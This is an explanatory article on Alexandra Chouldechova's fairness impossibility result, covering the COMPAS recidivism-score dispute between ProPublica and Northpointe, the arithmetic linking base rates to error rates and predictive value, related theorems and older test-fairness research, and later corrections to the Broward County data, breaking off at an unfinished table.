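# Alexandra Chouldechova's "Fair prediction with disparate impact" and its impossibility result

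## What was the dispute over COMPAS that the paper set out to explain?

Jails, courts and probation offices in the United States use risk assessment instruments, which score a defendant's chance of committing another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, argued that one of these instruments, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. The company that sells COMPAS and a separate group of researchers analyzed the same data and reported no such bias. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* explains how both sides could get their main figures right and still disagree. They relied on different tests of fairness, and those tests conflict when one group reoffends at a higher rate than the other.

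Chouldechova has a doctorate in statistics from Stanford and taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2014 to 2024, according to her Microsoft Research profile. She posted the paper in October 2016, revised it in February 2017 and published it that year in *Big Data* (volume 5, issue 2).

### The score and the records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of Northpointe, a company founded in 1989 that now does business as equivant. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, describes a questionnaire of 137 items, some answered by the defendant and some filled in from criminal records. The questionnaire asks, for instance, whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs, but it does not ask about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*,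 the risk score uses six inputs, not all 137 answers as many accounts say, and most of the other questions concern a defendant's needs. The company keeps the exact calculation secret. The score is a whole number from 1 to 10, which COMPAS labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using COMPAS scores in 2008. Its jails were crowded, and the sheriff's office wanted to identify people who could safely be released before trial so that it could avoid building another jail. Nearly everyone arrested in the county was then scored soon after booking, and the scores went to the judges who decided on pretrial release. The county did not use COMPAS in sentencing, though courts elsewhere did. The judge who ran most of the release hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on the scores for a couple of years,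 so a person wrongly labeled high risk in the Broward data was not necessarily jailed because of it.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters chose Broward County because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws. Through a records request to the sheriff, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

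Recidivism, or reoffending, meant a new arrest within two years of the score. The reporters excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. They took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within that time. Because the data came from arrest records, someone who committed a crime but was never caught counted as not having reoffended.

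ProPublica worked with more than one set of defendants, and people often confuse them. For regressions that needed details of each person's case it used 6,172 people. For a plain count of right and wrong labels it could do without those details, and it used 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. Chouldechova (2017) reports a sample of 6,150 defendants, 3,696 black and 2,454 white. Those are the black and white members of the 7,214-person file, in spite of how close the number comes to 6,172. (*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found an error in ProPublica's data that inflated the rate of reoffending but had little effect on the error rates at the centre of the dispute.)

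### Four rates from one table

Counting the prediction errors requires a cutoff, the score above which a defendant is classed as high risk. ProPublica set it at 4, so everyone with a medium or high score was classed as high risk. It chose this cutoff because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. The counts at that cutoff are as follows.

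| | Labelled low risk | Labelled high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 (true negatives) | 805 (false positives) | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 (false negatives) | 1,369 (true positives) | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 (true negatives) | 349 (false positives) | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 (false negatives) | 505 (true positives) | 966 |

The whole argument runs on four rates, and all of them come out of this table by division.

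| Rate | What it measures | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence (p) | Share of the group recorded as reoffending | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those who did not reoffend, the share labelled high risk | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Of those who reoffended, the share labelled low risk | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
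| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of those labelled high risk, the share who reoffended | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

COMPAS's wrong high-risk labels can be measured as a share of the defendants who did not reoffend or as a share of those labeled high-risk. The 805 black defendants who were labeled high-risk but did not reoffend made up 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of black defendants labeled high-risk. The 349 white defendants who were labeled high-risk but did not reoffend made up 23% and 41% of the corresponding white groups. COMPAS therefore treated black defendants much worse by the first measure and white defendants slightly worse by the second.

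### ProPublica's charge

*Machine Bias* came out on May 23, 2016, and based its case on COMPAS's error rates. COMPAS mislabelled similar shares of the two groups, 36% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants, but the kinds of error differed. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than black ones to be labelled low risk.

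ProPublica used a regression to try to rule out longer records or more serious charges as the explanation for the racial disparity. After adjusting for criminal history, age, gender, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, it found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

The standard behind the charge is what Chouldechova calls **error rate balance**: at a given cutoff, the FPR is the same for both groups, and so is the FNR. In symbols, let S be the score, c the cutoff, R the group (b for black, w for white), and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for a person who reoffends and Y = 0 for one who does not. Error rate balance then requires two equalities:

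$$P(S > c \mid Y = 0, R = b) = P(S > c \mid Y = 0, R = w)$$

$$P(S \le c \mid Y = 1, R = b) = P(S \le c \mid Y = 1, R = w)$$

With 45% against 23% and 28% against 48%, COMPAS fails both.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page technical report. Its main objection, summarised in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates. By the statistics the company considered correct, the score was equally accurate for both groups. It described the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are spread differently.

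Northpointe's preferred test was **predictive parity**, which holds when the PPV at a given cutoff is the same for both groups:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S > c, R = b) = P(Y = 1 \mid S > c, R = w)$$

There is a good practical case for requiring a risk label to carry the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. A judge at a release hearing knows the label but not the outcome, so the judge needs to know how likely a person with that label is to reoffend. If that chance depended on race, the same label would mean different things for black and white defendants. COMPAS comes close to meeting this standard, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants it labeled higher risk went on to reoffend. Both sides accepted these figures, which ProPublica itself had published, but disagreed about whether they settled the question of COMPAS's fairness.

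In July 2016 ProPublica published two replies and stood by its findings. It accepted that a group with more rearrests would have more people in the higher-risk category, but it did not think this explained enough. COMPAS had put 59% of black defendants in that category, while 51% of black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. ProPublica also quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought such a system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and yet "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". This is probably the fairest short account of the dispute, because a judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given label is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be labeled higher risk.

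ProPublica sometimes confused the two questions, though its mistakes did not affect the error rates themselves. Its reply to the company described the 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants rated higher risk, when they are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, but its own table shows that 59% of these white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of the black defendants. ProPublica had inferred the claim from likelihood ratios, which measure how much a label changes a group's initial odds of reoffending. The ratio was larger for white defendants, but their base rate was low enough that those with higher scores were still slightly less likely to reoffend.

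### The reply from test theory

A further defence of COMPAS came in September 2016 from researchers outside the company. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, took their standard from educational and psychological testing, where a test is free of predictive bias if a given score goes with the same average result in every group. Chouldechova calls this **calibration**. For every possible score s,

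$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, R = w)$$

They checked it on the 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's smaller file. Among people rated low risk, 35% of black and 29% of white defendants reoffended. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium risk, and 75% and 73% for high risk. They also ran regressions that predicted rearrest from score, age and gender. Adding race made no significant difference, and the link between score and rearrest was equally steep for both groups. A given COMPAS score therefore meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants. Black defendants got higher scores on average, but on this view that isn't evidence of bias as long as higher scores go with more arrests.

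Some of their other objections are weaker. They pointed out that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is at least as much a complaint about Broward County, since ProPublica had tested the score on the people the county was scoring. They also faulted ProPublica for combining three risk levels into two, and recounted with medium scores treated as low risk. The false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the disparity remained. ProPublica had run the same check on its larger file and got 16% and 5%.

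Flores and colleagues feared that a mistaken accusation of bias would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment and lead courts to return to unaided judgement, which decades of research had found predicts less accurately. They were not endorsing COMPAS in particular, or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

### Calibration is not predictive parity

The two defences of COMPAS sound alike, and Chouldechova at first treated them as nearly the same claim. In the first version of the paper (Chouldechova 2016), she based her argument on calibration and stated that a calibrated score must have equal PPVs. In the February 2017 revision, she withdrew that statement and defined the two criteria separately.

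A calibrated score can have a different PPV in each group because calibration is assessed at each score separately, while the PPV pools everyone above the cutoff. Suppose everyone above the cutoff scores either 5 or 10, and in both groups half of those who score 5 and 80% of those who score 10 reoffend. The score is then calibrated above the cutoff. But if four in five of one group's high-risk members score 5, and four in five of the other's score 10, the PPV is 56% in the first group and 74% in the second. Calibration guarantees predictive parity only in special cases, such as a score with just two values.

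Chouldechova ran the three checks on the Broward data and found that the COMPAS score was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above. It failed error rate balance across the range of cutoffs, including the cutoff of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. This left open whether the failure was a flaw in COMPAS that better questions or a better formula could fix, or whether no score could pass all three tests at once.

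## Why can the fairness criteria not all hold at once?

Chouldechova proves that if two groups reoffend at different rates, and a high-risk label is equally reliable for both (equal positive predictive value, or PPV), the groups must differ in their false positive rate (FPR), their false negative rate (FNR) or both. This follows from arithmetic, because any three of a group's reoffending rate, PPV, FPR and FNR determine the fourth. A better formula would not have avoided the conflict unless it never wrongly labeled anyone high risk.

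### One equation from four counts

Let TP, FP, TN and FN be the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group. Three ratios of these counts matter.

The number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{TP+FN}{FP+TN}$$

The number of wrong high-risk labels for each right one is

$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV} = \frac{FP}{TP}$$

And the share of reoffenders who get the high-risk label is

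$$1-FNR = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Multiply the three together. TP + FN cancels, TP cancels, and what remains is FP/(FP + TN), which is the false positive rate. So

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The COMPAS counts at ProPublica's cutoff bear this out.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders per non-reoffender | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 |
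| Wrong high-risk labels per right one | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 |
| Share of reoffenders labelled high risk | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 |
| Product (the FPR) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The table shows why the black FPR is 1.91 times the white one. The odds of reoffending are 1.63 times as high for black defendants. The share of reoffenders whom COMPAS labeled high-risk was also 1.38 times as large for black defendants, and at a given PPV, labeling more reoffenders high-risk means labeling more non-reoffenders high-risk too. The slightly higher PPV for black defendants partly offset these differences, multiplying the ratio by 0.85.

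### The proof

Suppose the PPV is the same in both groups, and so is the FNR. Then the last two factors in the equation multiply to the same number in both groups. Call it k:

$$FPR = k \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) grows with p. So as long as k is above zero, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR, and the two FPRs can be equal only if the base rates are equal.

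Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 51% and 39%. The first group has 510 reoffenders, of whom 306 get the high-risk label. A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong high-risk labels for every three right ones, so 204 of the 490 non-reoffenders also get the label, an FPR of 42%. In the second group, 234 of the 390 reoffenders and 156 of the 610 non-reoffenders get the label, an FPR of 26%. The group with the higher base rate has more wrong high-risk labels and fewer non-reoffenders, so its FPR is higher.

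By the same equation, predictive parity requires the ratio of FPR to (1 − FNR) to be larger in the group with the higher base rate. It must be larger by a factor equal to the ratio of the two groups' odds, which is about 1.63 for base rates of 51% and 39%. A score can meet this requirement with a higher FPR in that group, a higher FNR or both. If the PPVs and FPRs match, the FNRs must therefore differ. COMPAS had a lower FNR for black defendants, the group with the higher base rate, which widened the gap in FPRs.

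The equation is Bayes' theorem in disguise. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-FNR}{FPR}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. A label can have the same PPV in both groups only if its likelihood ratio is larger in the group with the lower base rate. ProPublica calculated ratios of 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and later held them against COMPAS. Because predictive parity requires a gap in this direction, the gap cannot be evidence that the label is less reliable for one race.

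### Where the conflict disappears

Equal base rates remove the conflict but do not guarantee a fair score. With equal base rates and equal PPVs, one group can have both a higher FPR and a lower FNR than the other, though the arithmetic does not require it.

The other exception is when k is zero, which happens when the PPV is 1. If a label goes to half the reoffenders in each group and to nobody else, it goes to 255 and 195 people in the two groups of 1,000. The PPV is then 1, the FPR is 0 and the FNR is 0.5 in both groups, so predictive parity and error rate balance both hold despite the different base rates. This label misses half the reoffenders, so the exception covers much more than perfect prediction. The criteria can also hold for a useless label. If every high-risk label is wrong, the PPV is 0 and the FNR is 1 in both groups, and the FPRs can be equal as well.

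The October 2016 version of the paper states that the PPV and the base rate lie strictly between 0 and 1. The 2017 text omits this condition, so its claim is slightly too broad. The omission makes no difference for COMPAS, because about four in ten of its high-risk labels were wrong, which puts its PPV at about 0.6.

### What the revision corrected

Chouldechova made a more serious change to the theorem itself. The 2016 version stated the impossibility for calibrated scores and relied on the claim, which she called "easily verified", that calibration guarantees equal PPVs. She later withdrew that claim and stated the result for predictive parity instead.

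The two criteria differ enough that the impossibility holds for one but not the other. In the invented example below, the two lower scores count as low risk and the two higher ones as high risk. Half of group A's high-risk members have the top score, but only a fifth of group B's do.

| Risk at this score | Group A: people | Group A: reoffend | Group B: people | Group B: reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
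| 20% | 250 | 50 | 1,660 | 332 |
| 40% | 750 | 300 | 885 | 354 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 1,820 | 910 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 455 | 364 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,820 | 1,960 |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since each value corresponds to the same risk in both groups. The base rates are 50% and 41%, yet both groups have an FPR of 35% (350 of 1,000 and 1,001 of 2,860) and an FNR of 35% (350 of 1,000 and 686 of 1,960). The PPVs differ, at 65% and 56%. Calibration and error rate balance at a cutoff can therefore coexist with unequal base rates. Researchers have since built scores that take advantage of this.

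The mistake has little effect on the paper's conclusions. The 2016 argument still holds if the high-risk and low-risk labels are themselves calibrated, and COMPAS came close enough to predictive parity for the paper's explanation of the dispute to remain sound. But the correction does change how the two defences of COMPAS compare, because Northpointe's test, predictive parity, makes some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, while the calibration test that Flores and colleagues used does not do so on its own.

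### A theorem about whole scores

A month before Chouldechova posted her paper, three computer scientists and economists at Cornell and Harvard had posted an impossibility theorem that does start from calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set aside cutoffs and looked at scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

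- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of v, a fraction v reoffend. A score of 0.3 has to mean a 30% risk, which is stricter than Chouldechova's definition, where the risk at each score need only be the same for both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

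The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates from labels to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

Their short version of the proof uses two straight lines. Take a group of N people, of whom μ reoffend. Calibration means that the scores of everyone in the group add up to μ, because at each score the total of the scores equals the number of reoffenders. Now let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Adding up the same scores in a different way gives

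$$(N-\mu)x + \mu y = \mu$$

This is the equation of a line in x and y, with one line for each group. If the balance conditions hold, x and y are the same for both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. Groups with equal base rates have the same line, so any point on it meets this requirement. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who will not reoffend then has a score of 0 and everyone who will has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

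Dividing by N and rearranging brings out the likeness to Chouldechova's equation:

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p} \times (1-y)$$

Here too, the odds of reoffending raise the scores of non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. The invented score above shows how the two results differ, since a calibrated score can balance the errors at a chosen cutoff and still fail the balance conditions as a whole. The average score of reoffenders is 0.58 in group A and 0.49 in group B, and for non-reoffenders the averages are 0.43 and 0.35.

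The exceptions also differ. A label with a PPV of 1 that misses half the reoffenders in each group satisfies Chouldechova's criteria but not those of Kleinberg and colleagues, because their calibration condition also covers the low scores. If this label were applied to the earlier example with 1,000 people in each group, 34% of those labelled low risk would reoffend in one group and 24% in the other. Neither theorem implies the other. Chouldechova requires only that the high-risk label be equally reliable in both groups, so her theorem has to allow a wider exception.

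Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The closer the conditions come to holding exactly, the closer prediction must be to perfect or the base rates to equal. They did not recommend any of the conditions over the others. The theorem applies however people arrive at the scores, including when a judge estimates risks by hand.

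### The version in the Washington Post

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) explained the argument in words for the general public in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, published in the *Washington Post* on October 17, 2016. They assumed that black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate within each of two categories, low risk and medium-or-high risk. A group's overall rate is the average of its two category rates, weighted by the share of its members in each, so the group that reoffends more must have a larger share in the riskier category. Non-reoffenders in that category also make up a larger share of the group, while non-reoffenders overall make up a smaller share, so the group's FPR must be higher.

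Predictive parity requires only the high-risk label to be equally reliable for both groups. If the low-risk label is equally reliable too, the direction of the disparity is fixed, and the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR and the lower FNR. COMPAS fits this extra assumption only loosely, since black defendants labelled low risk reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label.

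Kleinberg and colleagues list Chouldechova's work, and that of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, as concurrent with their own. Chouldechova's first version credits Kleinberg's group with independently making the same observation, and her revision adds that Corbett-Davies's group reached the same conclusion about predictive parity and error rates. All three found versions of the same result within about two months, and all knew of the COMPAS dispute.

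### Psychologists had been here before

The conflict was about 45 years old when Chouldechova's paper appeared. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring and in federally funded education, American psychologists spent a decade trying to define a fair test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that work and matches its definitions to the modern ones.

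Anne Cleary, who worked for the company behind the SAT, proposed the first standard. She considered a test biased against a group if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for its members. This is close to the calibration standard that Flores and colleagues later applied to COMPAS. Critics objected that her standard ignored the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when base rates differ. One of them, Robert Thorndike, proposed in 1971 that the share of each group selected should be proportional to the share able to succeed. He wrote that the individual and group definitions of fairness "will always be in conflict".

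That same year Richard Darlington expressed the rival definitions in terms of the correlations among group, score and outcome, and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's were incompatible. Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2 and the correlation between score and outcome is 0.5. Cleary's standard then requires the correlation between group and score to be 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third standard, under which group membership has no effect on the score once the outcome is taken into account, requires 0.2 times 0.5, or 0.1. The three agree only if the score predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same exceptions in 2016. When the variables follow a joint normal distribution, Cleary's standard corresponds to calibration and the third to equal errors, so Darlington's result was very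 close to their theorem for that special case.

Others stated the criteria in the form used in the COMPAS dispute. Robert Linn described equal PPVs in 1973 without recommending them. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring equal rates of correct selection and correct rejection, which is equivalent to error rate balance.

Worked examples also showed the conflict. In *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, Cole argued that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of being selected whichever group they come from, which amounts to an equal FNR. In one of her cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given score predicts the same performance in both groups, but 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. A single cutoff admits 4.5% of the minority group and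 23.9% of the majority. It treats equal scores alike but is unfair by Cole's standard, because capable minority applicants have a lower chance of admission than capable majority applicants. To give both the same 32% chance, the college has to set a lower cutoff for the minority group, and it then admits 16.4% of that group.

Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, expressed equal PPVs and equal selection rates among successful people using the same four-cell table and warned that the two criteria could conflict. In simulations, she found "no compelling statistical reason" to prefer either. But she had drawn her minority and majority samples from the same population, where the base rates are equal apart from chance and the conflict does not arise. She acknowledged that real minority and majority applicants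 often differ.

Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, because nobody could say which one should prevail. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts showed that a test that measures a trait in the same way in two groups will generally not have equal error rates in both. If the groups differ only in their average level of the trait, the group with the higher average will have the lower FNR and the higher PPV. Black defendants had both in the Broward County COMPAS data.

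Earlier work had already shown that fairness criteria conflict, though neither version of Chouldechova's paper cites Darlington, Thorndike or Cole. She contributed a short, exact equation that requires only a table of four counts, without normal distributions or correlations. Anyone could check it against the figures in a public dispute under way at the time. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a more general proof, which covers any way of assigning scores and extends to approximate fairness.

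## What harm did the paper find, and can the data support it?

Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. With Broward County's error rates and a sentencing range of 0 to 12 months, black defendants who did not reoffend would get about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. The sentencing rule behind this figure is hypothetical, since the county did not use COMPAS in sentencing. The error rates are reliable as a description of who was arrested again, but it is much less certain how well they describe who committed new crimes.

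The gap in error rates also appears at the cutoff of 7 that some critics preferred, so it does not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff. Chouldechova thought the error rates at such a high cutoff were hard to reconcile with earlier estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### From a label to a longer sentence

Suppose that guidelines allow a penalty T anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. Under what the paper calls the MinMax policy, low-risk defendants get the minimum and high-risk defendants get the maximum:

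$$T = \begin{cases} t_{\min} & \text{if } S \le c \\ t_{\max} & \text{if } S > c \end{cases}$$

The February 2017 preprint mistakenly swaps the two penalties. Chouldechova's October 2016 version and the proof in the 2017 appendix both give them as above.

Among people who do not reoffend, the FPR is the share who get the maximum. Their average penalty is therefore the minimum plus the FPR times the width of the range, and the gap between the groups is

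$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(FPR_b - FPR_w)$$

Among people who do reoffend, everyone except the false negatives gets the maximum, so the order of the groups flips:

$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(FNR_w - FNR_b)$$

With a range of 0 to 12 months and ProPublica's cutoff, the average sentences come out as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 12 × 0.448 = 5.38 months | 12 × 0.235 = 2.81 months | 2.57 months |
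| Reoffended | 12 × 0.720 = 8.64 months | 12 × 0.523 = 6.27 months | 2.37 months |

Black defendants who did not reoffend would get sentences almost as long, on average, as those of white defendants who did. If the minimum sentence is no jail, a black non-reoffender is 1.9 times as likely as a white one to go to jail.

The paper also sets an upper limit on the harm. The two groups' COMPAS score distributions have a non-overlap of 24.5%, so at any cutoff, the shares of each group labelled high risk can differ by at most 24.5 percentage points. At ProPublica's cutoff of 4, the shares were 58.8% and 34.8%, a difference of 24.0 points. Among all defendants, whether or not they reoffended, that cutoff therefore produces nearly the largest racial gap in penalties that any cutoff could.

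Chouldechova used "penalty" loosely to cover both higher bail and longer sentences. Her formulas do not describe programmes that respond to a high score with help, which is how the federal probation system's risk tool is meant to be used. They also treat reoffending as fixed before the penalty begins. In practice, more time in jail can prevent some crimes and lead to others, so the policy could change who counts as a reoffender.

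### What the Broward records add

To check whether the FPR gap comes from defendants with long records or serious charges, Chouldechova split the defendants by number of prior offences, then did the same for those charged only with misdemeanours, the least serious category. FPRs rose with the number of priors in both races, but considerable gaps between them remained even among people with few priors.

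She then ran a logistic regression on the defendants who did not reoffend, to predict which had a score above 4. With race as the only predictor, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of priors and whether the charge was a misdemeanour, they were 1.72 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.0. These are ratios of odds, which are larger here than the ratios of probabilities. The unadjusted 2.6 corresponds to a high-risk label for 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white defendants who did not.

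The adjusted figure rules out those four factors as a full explanation, at least in the simple form the regression gave them. It does not show that COMPAS penalises race as such, because the score has inputs that the regression leaves out and the theorem also applies within subgroups. If black defendants with a given record are rearrested more often than white defendants with the same record, a label that is equally reliable for both groups will still produce unequal error rates between them.

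Finally, Chouldechova simulated sentences for the Broward defendants under Pennsylvania's guidelines, because Pennsylvania law allows risk scores in sentencing. She matched each charge to an approximate level of gravity on the state's sentencing grid. The grid also requires a prior record score, but the Broward data lacked the detail to calculate one, so she gave everyone a score of 1. She tried the MinMax policy and a smoother one, in which the sentence rises in equal steps from the minimum at a COMPAS score of 1 to the maximum at 10. Under both policies, black defendants got longer average sentences than white defendants, both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. The differences were significant at every level of gravity except the highest, first-degree felonies, which had few defendants.

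This analysis illustrates the formulas more than it separately tests them. Because everyone had the same prior record score, people facing the same level of charge had the same sentencing range, and any racial gap between them had to come from COMPAS. The smoother policy does show that the harm comes from more than reducing ten scores to two labels. The gap under that policy depends on the difference in average scores, which is the quantity in the balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues.

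There is only thin evidence on whether COMPAS did comparable harm in Broward. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, points to research in which many judges ignored the recommendations of risk tools. Other studies it cites suggest that judges may depart from the tools more often for black defendants than for white ones, with unclear effects on who stays in jail. But *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, by the economist Matias Barenstein, cites a 2018 working paper by Cowgill that found an effect in the Broward data at the cutoffs between risk categories. That is some evidence that the labels mattered, even though the county's main release judge told ProPublica he had stopped relying on them.

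### The 998 people who should not have been in the file

Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's two-year file, which Chouldechova had used, by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores. ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but it kept the 998 who had.

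The file therefore had 44% more reoffenders than it should have, and its overall reoffending rate was 45.1%, compared with a corrected rate of 36.2%. Barenstein checked this with a survival analysis, which can also use people with shorter follow-up. The estimated two-year rate was 34% in the full set of 10,331 defendants and 46% in ProPublica's two-year file.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
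|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The FPRs cannot change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the correction removes only reoffenders. For the same reason, the correction does not affect Chouldechova's regression or her comparison by prior record. The FNRs barely move because the 998 people removed had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. Of the 998, 62% had medium or high scores, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. In the 12-month example, the gap for non-reoffenders stays at 2.6 months and the gap for reoffenders grows from 2.4 to 2.5 months.

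The theorem is algebra, so correcting the data cannot change it. The correction lowers both groups' base rates but raises the ratio of black defendants' odds of reoffending to white defendants' odds from 1.63 to 1.73. The larger that ratio is, the more imbalance in error rates predictive parity forces, so the conflict in this case becomes slightly worse.

The corrected data weaken the claim that COMPAS met predictive parity. The PPV gap was 3.8 percentage points in the original file and is 6.0 points in the corrected one. In a standard test of two proportions, using the counts in Barenstein's appendix, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the original one about 5% of the time, which is borderline. For the corrected gap, the probability is below 1%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. COMPAS therefore probably did not meet predictive parity at ProPublica's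 cutoff, though it came fairly close.

The unequal PPVs do little to weaken Chouldechova's explanation of the dispute. The high-risk label was more reliable for black defendants, which narrowed the FPR gap that ProPublica complained about. If the PPVs had been equal and COMPAS had still given the high-risk label to 72% of black reoffenders and 51% of white ones, as in the corrected file, the black FPR would have been 2.4 times the white one instead of 1.9 times. Unequal PPVs also do not show that the score was miscalibrated, since black defendants above the cutoff could have had higher scores. But the correction does make the label look weaker overall. In the corrected file, slightly more than half of the white defendants with medium or high scores did not reoffend.

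Northpointe also used ProPublica's data and missed the same mistake, as did Flores and colleagues. Barenstein also listed problems he did not try to fix. ProPublica had left 756 people out of the two-year file for no clear reason, and had calculated defendants' ages as of April 2016 instead of the date they were scored. It is also unclear whether the records would include crimes that defendants committed after moving to another state.

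### Arrests are not offences

Removing the 998 corrects the count of people arrested again, but the data still omit crimes that led to no arrest. Chouldechova called this a key limitation of her analysis. According to FBI figures she cited, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some people counted as "did not reoffend" must therefore have reoffended. If police catch offenders of one race more often than the other, fairness tests based on arrests could mislead.

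Chouldechova pursued the problem with Fogliato and G'Sell in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), where they asked how many hidden reoffenders it would take to overturn the findings about COMPAS. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for black defendants were complete, so every hidden reoffender was white. They conceded that this was implausible, but one can read the number as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with black defendants.

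Suppose 12% of the white defendants, about 294 people, reoffended without being arrested. Both groups would then have a true reoffending rate of about 51%, and the theorem would no longer rule out having both predictive parity and equal error rates. The formulas of Fogliato and colleagues give the following results for the Broward counts.

| Labels of the 294 hidden white reoffenders | White FPR | White FNR | White PPV |
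|---|---|---|---|
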